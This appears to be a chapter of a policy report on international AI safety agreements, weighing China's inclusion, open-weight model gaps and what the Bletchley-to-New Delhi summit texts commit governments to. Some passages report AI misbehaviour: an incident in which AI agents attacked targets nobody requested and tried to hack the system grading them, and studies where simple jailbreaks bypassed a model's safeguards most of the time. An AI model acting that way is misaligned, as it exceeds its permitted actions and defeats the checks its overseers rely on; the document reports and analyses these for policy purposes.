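The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The limit was zero for both, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States to meet it. Each country also let the other's inspectors check its missile bases, watch the destruction and keep a permanent post outside one of its missile factories. Soviet governments had resisted such intrusive inspections for decades.

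Downs and colleagues count the INF Treaty among the deeper arms agreements, but they caution that it is hard to know what the Soviet Union would have done without it, because the country was changing quickly under Gorbachev and soon ceased to exist. They compare the problem to measuring NATO's achievements by contrasting Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. This is a fair reason not to credit the treaty with every destroyed missile. It applies less to the inspections, since neither government would have let the other's officers live beside a missile factory without a treaty requiring it.

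So the same two rivals could sign an agreement that changed almost nothing and, eight years later, one that changed a great deal. In Underdal's terms, the less willing side's ceiling had risen. A state's ceiling depends on the issue and the time, so a government that will accept only a 2 on one question may accept a 9 on another.

The treaty lasted three decades. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned missile. Downs and his co-authors would have expected much this kind of cheating from a deep agreement without enforcement. When the United States withdrew in 2019, American officials also complained that China had never been a member and could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

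## Is an agreement on catastrophic risk worth much without China?

A country that stays out, as China did with the INF Treaty, can make some agreements worthless but barely weaken others, depending on how the members' efforts combine.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where every citizen owns a wedge of land running down to the sea. Each builds a dike along their own coast and decides how high to make it. In a storm, the sea comes over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so a citizen who builds twice as high as the neighbours gets no extra protection. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

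More often, efforts add up. If ten factories dump waste into a river, the harm to people downstream depends on the total, and a factory that cuts its waste by a ton lowers that total by a ton whatever the other nine do. In a problem like this, a group that leaves out a reluctant member still gets the full value of its own precautions, while on the island it may get nothing from them.

Hirshleifer also found that free-riding is less of a problem on the island, because citizens who neglect their dikes flood their own land along with everyone else's. This is reassuring only if they are all about equally concerned about floods. Someone who lives on a hill may build a low dike, leaving the others less protected.

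### The five states again

In the five-state example, the strictest safety rules the states would accept were 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2. Suppose these states have 50, 10, 10, 5 and 25 per cent of the world's frontier AI capability. The fifth state is the rival, and it takes precautions worth 1 if the others leave it out. If efforts add up, overall safety is the sum of each state's precautions multiplied by its share of capability. If safety depends on the weakest link, it equals the lowest level of precautions that any state takes.

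| Agreement | What the five states do | Added up | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule with the rival | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Stricter rule without the rival | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Differentiated commitments | 9, 8, 7, 6, 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Rule without the rival, if the others fear falling behind | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

For example, the four members together have 75 per cent of the capability, so the sum for the stricter rule is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75.

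The numbers are only illustrative. There is no actual 0-to-10 scale of precautions, and nobody knows how much of the danger comes from each country. But the example shows how much depends on the type of problem. Leaving out the rival more than doubles the result if efforts add up, but halves it if the result depends on the weakest link. When efforts add up, leaving out the rival would remain the better choice unless the rival had over 80 per cent of the capability.

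The last row shows a race, in which the four members fear the unconstrained rival and so will accept only a 3 instead of a 6. The smaller group then loses most of its advantage, even though each member's effort still adds to the total. If the members would accept no more than a 2, they would do better to let the rival in.

The first row assumes that states do no more than the rule requires, which counts against the broad agreement. If the four keener states kept to a 6 at home while the shared rule was a 2, the sum would be 5.0, and they would have lost nothing by including the rival. A summit declaration doesn't stop any government from doing more. It might still weaken domestic rules if companies could point to the shared rule and ask their governments why they should do better.

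Differentiated commitments rank first or tie for first in both columns, as Michael Gilligan would have expected. A host therefore needs to know which type of problem AI is only if a uniform rule is all they can get.

### Which risks are like the island?

The risk of misuse from downloadable models depends largely on the least guarded ones. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who wants help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon can choose the least guarded model that is good enough, so other companies' safeguards won't stop them. The developer can't reverse the release either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights.

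The Next Web was writing about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, the model refused none of the tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is better at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. They published the study for Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so a second opinion would be useful. The American government's AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was milder about the earlier model, rating its performance on safeguards and security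 as "mixed" in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Hirshleifer's island, however, leaves out time, which matters a good deal here. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber-attacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A few months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic could not keep the capability from attackers permanently, but defenders had those months to make repairs. So a leader's precautions are worth something while its lead lasts, even if its rival takes none.

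Each developer's precautions against loss of control help whatever the other does, as with the factories on the river, even though one escaped system could harm everybody. This differs from a weakest-link problem like the dikes, where the sea comes in at the lowest one, because each developer has its own separate chance of an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one developer reduces its own chance to 2 per cent, the total falls to about 12 per cent, and if both do, to about 4 per cent. The careful developer can't bring the total below 10 per cent by itself, though, so a very ambitious safety target would still need both.

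The leading developers probably also contribute more than their share of this danger, because the most capable models could do the most damage if they got out of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading their performance. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. An agreement without China would cover them, and would therefore do a lot about the accidents we know of. (We may know less about Chinese accidents.)

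Competitive pressure to cut testing, the last row of the table, differs from both of these because it changes how strong a safeguard anyone is willing to build. Qi (2026) cited Reuters reports of two American examples in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted AI labs to answer for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

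Engineers in China feel the pressure too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. He wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway. He therefore felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

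If these people mean what they say, an agreement that included China could make every other member willing to accept more. That is a strong reason to include China in an agreement about the pace of development, even for risks where efforts add up. But it is hard to know how far to trust this argument, because a politician who dislikes regulation can use China as an excuse and might find another one if China signed. Liu was also talking about "other companies", many of which compete within the same country, and a treaty with Beijing would not address the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

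Finally, China's membership hardly matters for some safety work. Hirshleifer described a third type of problem, the "best shot", in which only the greatest effort counts. If one laboratory found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and published it, everyone could use it, whether or not their country had signed an agreement, though they would still have to be willing to.

### How far behind is China?

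A country outside an agreement can undermine it only if it can build dangerous AI. In 2023 the best-known Chinese chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT, and a group without China could reasonably claim to include nearly everyone who mattered. By the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were months behind the American ones, though how many months depends on the test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka noted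 that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap at the frontier could be larger.

The gap looks wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber skills from the research group Epoch AI, and that it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a slightly smaller gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

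The smaller estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material from public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide.

It is also unclear whether China is catching up. The British figures suggest it is, at least in hacking. But Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubted that China could compete at the frontier at all, saying it lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data it would need.

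None of these figures can be converted into the 25 per cent in the five-state example. A country's best model can be three months behind while the number of copies it can run is much further behind. For misuse, though, the best downloadable model matters more than the number of data centres, because attackers use their own computers.

If every Chinese open-weight model vanished, attackers could still download Ergo, which by Raschka's measure was only about three months behind Kimi in ability. An agreement that restrained Chinese developers but left American ones free to publish their weights would delay attackers by roughly three months. To gain more time, the like-minded states would also have to restrain their own open-weight developers.

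American companies can also build Chinese open-weight models into their own products, so Chinese developers' decisions about safety can affect customers in California even if no Chinese official ever attends a summit. The US government can address this part of the problem alone, for example by barring the models from federal contract work, but it can't do the same about criminals who download them.

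### Setting terms first

The best-known plan for leaving China until later is the "entente" of democracies that Amodei proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep rivals from getting the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to take the same bargain than to keep competing.

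Admitting the rival later does better than simply excluding it. In the five-state example, the four members get 4.75 straight away. If the rival later joins on easier terms, with a 2 for itself and a 6 for everyone else, the sum rises to 5.0 and the weakest link to 2. The members don't have to weaken the agreement, because they finish writing it before the reluctant state joins. China accepted this kind of arrangement when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, under rules that other countries had mostly written.

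In September 2026 Amodei still put coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, but he now called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

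Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was mostly about what a government can do at home. Its five proposed principles for legislation include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But Amodei began from the premise that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously", which is hard to reconcile with leaving anyone until last. Whether someone can misuse a system depends on the safeguards its developer chose, and this applies to developers in Beijing as much as to those in San Francisco.

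Another problem with the plan is that a coalition can dictate terms only while it is ahead, and going slower reduces its lead. Amodei's November proposals include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. By Raschka's measure, China's best open model was 93 days behind. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, since American labs have unreleased models and the wait would not stop all their other work. But a few such waits could use up most of the coalition's lead if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

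Amodei wants to slow China down by other means. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington in his September essay not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These measures would protect the lead if they worked, but they would be an odd way to begin negotiating with the Chinese government.

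### What if China signs and does nothing?

Liz Truss's objection, that nobody could expect China to keep its word, is mainly a reason not to lower other states' precautions in exchange for its promise. Suppose that all five states in the example sign a uniform rule of 2 and the rival stays at 1. The sum is then 1.75 and the weakest link is 1, which is worse than anything in the table. The four keener states have lowered their own precautions and gained nothing. With differentiated commitments, the same cheating only reduces the sum from 6.8 to 6.55, because the others never lowered their precautions, provided they don't retaliate by doing less.

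How easily China could cheat on an agreement depends on what it promises. If it promised that its companies would not release dangerous open-weight models without adequate safeguards, outsiders could check by testing the released models. CAISI, AISI, SaferAI and Anthropic have all tested Z.ai's models without inspectors in Beijing. Testing after release comes too late to take a model back, but it would show whether China had kept its promise, and expecting to be caught would give China a reason to keep it.

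A promise about what happens inside a laboratory before release would be much harder to check. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in laboratories for this purpose, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers them the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. It is hard to imagine Chinese companies admitting American evaluators on these terms, or American companies admitting Chinese ones. Soviet inspectors did eventually live beside an American missile factory, which had also been hard to imagine, but they had an easier task because missiles are easier to count than training runs.

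### What people in China reply

Chinese officials and scholars mostly accept that AI is dangerous. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries and finds similar worries about AI systems escaping human control. For example, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for people who took such risks seriously, so their collection shows that the view is respectable in China but not how common it is.

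Many of these people also think that the world's safety depends on its least careful country. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that countries struggle to contain AI's risks by regulating alone, and that "no nation can remain unaffected". They wanted a global system centred on the United Nations. They also argued that export controls had failed to stop AI from spreading and had made countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

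The reaction to Amodei's September essay supports that last point. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks Stan quoted from Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to hold China back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

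Xiang's complaint identifies a real difficulty with setting terms first, even though Global Times chose whom to quote and angry statements are easy to make. The plan assumes that the rival's ceiling stays the same while the coalition works. If years of chip controls and talk of a Chinese "grave danger" lower that ceiling from 2 to 0, the coalition will have nobody to admit at the end. The participants in the GovAI workshop worried in 2023 that Beijing would reject rules it had no part in writing, and three years of export controls are unlikely to have made it more willing to accept them.

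A fair rejoinder is that if AI really is like Hirshleifer's island, China floods itself by building a low dike, so it has a reason to build a better one however rude Amodei is. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported that Chinese experts think no winner of the race could escape AI's risks. This must hold for China as well, so it is an odd reason to refuse to cooperate. The rejoinder fails only if Chinese leaders fear American domination more than the flood, and some probably do. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, an American commentator who agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, asked how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to lose everything once the coalition was far enough ahead might take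 more risks to prevent that lead.

A harder problem for those who want China included is that it seems least willing to compromise on the risk from openly released models, where its signature would matter most. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for making AI technologies publicly available under open-source terms, and Wu Zhaohui defended open release at Bletchley. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, believes that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it. People who hold this view see a limit on downloadable models as a way to keep the best technology under American control.

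Chinese developers have nevertheless shown some restraint without a treaty. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave selected security partners access and worked on its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

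The delay suggests that China would accept some limits on open models, which makes an agreement easier to reach. It also means that an agreement would add a little less, since Z.ai delayed without one. If Fasano and colleagues are right about how easily people could get past the safeguards afterwards, the delay wasn't enough.

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, thinks governments should stop hoping to keep such capabilities from attackers. His *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) agrees with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that organisations must prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. If he is right, even an agreement with China could only delay when anyone can download a given capability. The delay would still be worth having, because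 defenders need time for repairs. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Two weeks is a short head start against an attacker like that. A longer one would require both Chinese and American open-weight developers to agree, since either could end it by publishing first.

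## What do the four summit texts commit their signatories to?

No summit has asked open-weight developers for a delay of that kind. The governments that met at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi endorsed five texts (two at Seoul), none of which obliges a company to hold back a model or a government to stop one. The texts do contain promises, some more demanding than others. We can compare them by what a government would have to do, or fail to do, to break each one.

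### Who endorsed what

Newspapers and think tanks have given different numbers of signatories for the same text, so the numbers below come from the official lists.

| Text | States | Other endorsers | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, later 29 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
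| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | EU, a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New Zealand, the twenty-ninth state on the Bletchley list, joined almost a year after the summit, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

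The two Seoul texts came from different groups, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten states and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. These were the same ten states that had discussed testing at Bletchley without China. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU endorsed a much longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed Bletchley but are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. (Ireland belongs to the EU, which did endorse the statement, so Brazil's absence is harder to explain.)

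China attended the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement. The UK government's press release from that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, records that China took part in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, also placed China at the meetings but outside the agreement. It is unclear whether Chinese representatives objected to the wording or never had the chance to sign, and the same is true of the testing statement at Bletchley.

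Sources disagree most about how many signed the Paris statement. An early English release from the French presidency, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), listed 73 signatories, including the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumers' association, and counted Estonia twice. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 60: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. It has Cambodia where the early release repeated Estonia. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published an English copy with the same 60. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while the website Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two blocs. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (2025)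 gave the official figure and reported that the United States and Britain had refused to sign.

The New Delhi Declaration had 88 signatories, counting both countries and organisations, when it was published, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that there were 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. The declaration is by far the broadest of the five texts, both in the number of its signatories and in how much their interests differ.

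Eight states and the EU have endorsed all five texts. The eight are the ten states from the Seoul leaders' meeting, except the United States and Britain. The only texts that both the United States and China have endorsed are the first, the Bletchley Declaration, and the last, the New Delhi Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm, while the New Delhi Declaration never uses the word "risk", so endorsement by both powers tells us little about a text's content.

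### What the texts contain

The lengths in this table are approximate and leave out the lists of signatories.

| | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,140 | 680 | 1,770 | 790 | 890 |
| Catastrophic harms named | "Catastrophic" harm in general, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | None | Chemical and biological weapons | None | None |
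| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | No | Models that "evade human oversight" | No | No |
| Typical verbs | Resolve, affirm, encourage | Recognize, support, call for | Recognize, encourage, plan | Recognize, commend, note | Recognize, take note |
| Who must act on safety | Mostly developers | Developers and safety institutes | Governments, together with developers | Nobody in particular | Industry, voluntarily |
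| Deadline | Meet again in 2024 | None | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Follow-up body | A research network | A network of safety institutes, in an annex | No new one | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories on energy and jobs | Several voluntary platforms |

Only the Bletchley text contains the word "catastrophic". Its signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a cautious description of AI systems doing things nobody wanted.

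The Seoul ministers preferred the word "severe", but they were more specific about the risks. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so if it could escape human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models". No other summit text is as explicit about loss of control. Unlike the Bletchley text, however, the ministers' statement does not mention cybersecurity.

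The leaders, who had met a day earlier, wrote nothing comparable. Their declaration refers to a "broad range of risks" without specifying them. It also includes a call to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that appears in none of the other four texts. That call would have been awkward for China to endorse, but it specifies no action to take on a dangerous model.

In Paris the governments named one risk, to "information integrity", meaning roughly that AI could spread falsehoods on a large scale. In a footnote, they limited the statement to civil uses of AI and said earlier summits had done the same.

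The New Delhi Declaration weakened the wording further. At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of how to address them was "especially urgent". A sentence in the New Delhi text appears to be based on this one, but says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks", calls the work "important" rather than "especially urgent", and omits any mention of how to address the risks.

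### Reading the verbs

Diplomats choose verbs carefully. A government that "resolves" to do something states its own intention, one that "encourages" something asks others to do it, and one that "takes note" of something acknowledges that it exists.

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "resolve" four times. The governments resolve to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue, which are all promises to talk or study. They come closest to promising action when they say they will cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but each government decides for itself what is appropriate. The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

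The Seoul ministers' text uses the word "committed" four times, about supporting innovation, making AI resources more available, AI education and advances in AI technology, but never about safety. On safety, the ministers recognised their role, affirmed the importance of various things, and made plans. The British press release nevertheless announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The text's different wording on safety may not have been intended, since long texts have many drafters, but a government could use it as an excuse for not acting on safety.

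Much of the Paris statement describes what governments have already done, which doesn't commit them to anything more. The founding members "have launched" a platform for public-interest AI, and everyone "discussed" AI and energy. Only nine of the 58 states founded the platform. In the one sentence about future work on risk, the signatories promise to "keep addressing" the risks to information integrity and to "continue the work" on transparency. A government could sign without changing its plans, even if it was doing very little on either.

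In New Delhi the governments took note of initiatives six times, and nearly all of these initiatives were voluntary. They included a charter on spreading AI widely, a collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy, and a playbook on training workers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, about once every ninety words. The text ends with the governments "committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

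### Who has to do the work

The Bletchley declaration placed most of the responsibility on companies, which did not endorse it. Governments said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities. The governments' own task was to build "respective risk-based policies", which might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". As in the Bletchley testing statement, each government decides how much this requires of it.

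The Seoul ministers committed to somewhat more. They accepted a "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. In practice, these commitments mean very different things for different members. Rwanda and Chile had no frontier developers to supervise, so they could endorse the statement without having to act, while the United States had several. China, which had the second-largest group of developers, did not endorse the statement, so the commitments never applied to it.

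None of the texts restricts downloadable models, the area where China's signature would matter most. The later texts favour openness. The Paris statement describes its approach to solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", and the New Delhi Declaration includes favourable language on open-source applications "where appropriate". Both phrases leave governments free to regulate open models. But a Chinese or American developer that published a dangerous model would not be contradicting anything its government had endorsed at a summit, and could even quote the Paris text in its defence.

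### The promise of severe-risk thresholds

The most demanding promise in any of the five texts is near the end of the Seoul ministers' statement. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify severe-risk thresholds, the levels of model capability beyond which governments agree that the risk is severe unless safeguards are in place. They planned to do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit, which was just under nine months away.

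The sentence is heavily hedged. Ministers stated only an ambition to produce proposals for thresholds, so they could fail to produce even the proposals without breaking a promise. The British press release made a stronger claim, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The press office added the word "shared", though it is a fair reading of what ministers were trying to do. Despite the hedging, this is the only place in the five texts where governments named a deliverable, a subject and a date.

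The ministers wanted two kinds of threshold, one identifying a level of risk and the other defining the capabilities that could create it. For example, a risk threshold might forbid any model from adding more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic, while a capability threshold might forbid any model from guiding a biology student through making a dangerous virus. A laboratory can test only for capabilities, even though we care about the risk.

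Getting from one to the other takes a lot of guesswork. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people would like to cause a pandemic and know enough to follow instructions, and that a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. If one in a hundred of these people tries in a given year, there are ten attempts, and the model adds 9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which is nine times the limit. If only one in a thousand tries, there is one attempt, and the model adds 0.9 in 10,000, which is just within the limit. The model and the test results are the same in both cases, so whether the model stays within the limit depends on how many people would try, which nobody knows.

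Engineers in other industries have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a large accident down into small failures and gave each a probability. This works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine might fail, but people use frontier models for almost anything, so the list has no obvious end. After a workshop with 22 experts, the researchers concluded that the field has no consensus on which available methods are best. They also traced the effort to set such limits for AI to the Seoul summit and still described it as "emerging" more than two years later.

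### Did the thresholds arrive?

Governments did not publicly set international thresholds at the Paris summit, and its statement contains no proposals for any. The statement commends the earlier summits and "note[s] the voluntary commitments launched there". Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, was still urging governments in its *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* to "jointly take first steps" towards such thresholds, which suggests that they had not got far. Afterwards, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the summit had entirely ignored the Seoul promises it was supposed to build on. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, clearly disliked the summit, but the official text supports its complaint.

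*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (January 2026), found that there was still no single authoritative and universally accepted set of published thresholds of the kind the ministers had described. That is a higher standard than the ministers set themselves, since a proposal can exist without everyone accepting it. Officials may also have drafted proposals and kept them private. Still, if 27 governments had agreed on something by February 2025, it would be strange for none of them to mention it at a summit where it was due.

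The United States, Britain and 25 other governments missed the date they had promised to meet. Most of them were on good terms with each other, and China was not among them because it had not endorsed the promise. Blaming bad faith would be too harsh, given how hard the problem is, but the governments published neither a rough first attempt nor a note explaining why they needed more time.

Instead, companies have written their own thresholds. Sixteen developers, later twenty, pledged at Seoul to set and publish them, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published their safety frameworks. Those that did publish set different thresholds. Amazon's threshold for hacking is a model that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks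 on them. The start-up Magic set numerical thresholds, such as a model making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. xAI had no threshold for hacking and relied on its models refusing harmful requests.

A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but stay below another's, even if both companies followed their own rules. The January white paper found that company thresholds generally lack a detailed account of who would attack whom and how, and that government thresholds are "vague or high-level". Shared thresholds would have set a common limit, but the ministers never promised to do anything about a model that crossed it.

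### The promises that governments kept

Governments kept several of their other promises. They met again in 2024, as they had promised at Bletchley. Scientists wrote the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley and which the Seoul ministers had wanted finished before the Paris summit. The French hosts moved it to a side event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts the report among the goals the summit series achieved. The network of safety institutes that leaders described in an annex to the Seoul Declaration first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

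The Paris text also has a decent record on its own subjects. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and the head of the International Energy Agency announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Euronews (2025) that she was fairly positive about the environmental pledge, but she thought that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". The signatories also reaffirmed that they would start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) records that the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

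We can learn little about depth from these successes. The UN General Assembly had already agreed to the dialogue before Paris, and governments that like meeting would probably have met again anyway. The promises governments kept were mostly easy, like the easier music in Downs and colleagues' orchestra example, and the one they missed was the hardest.

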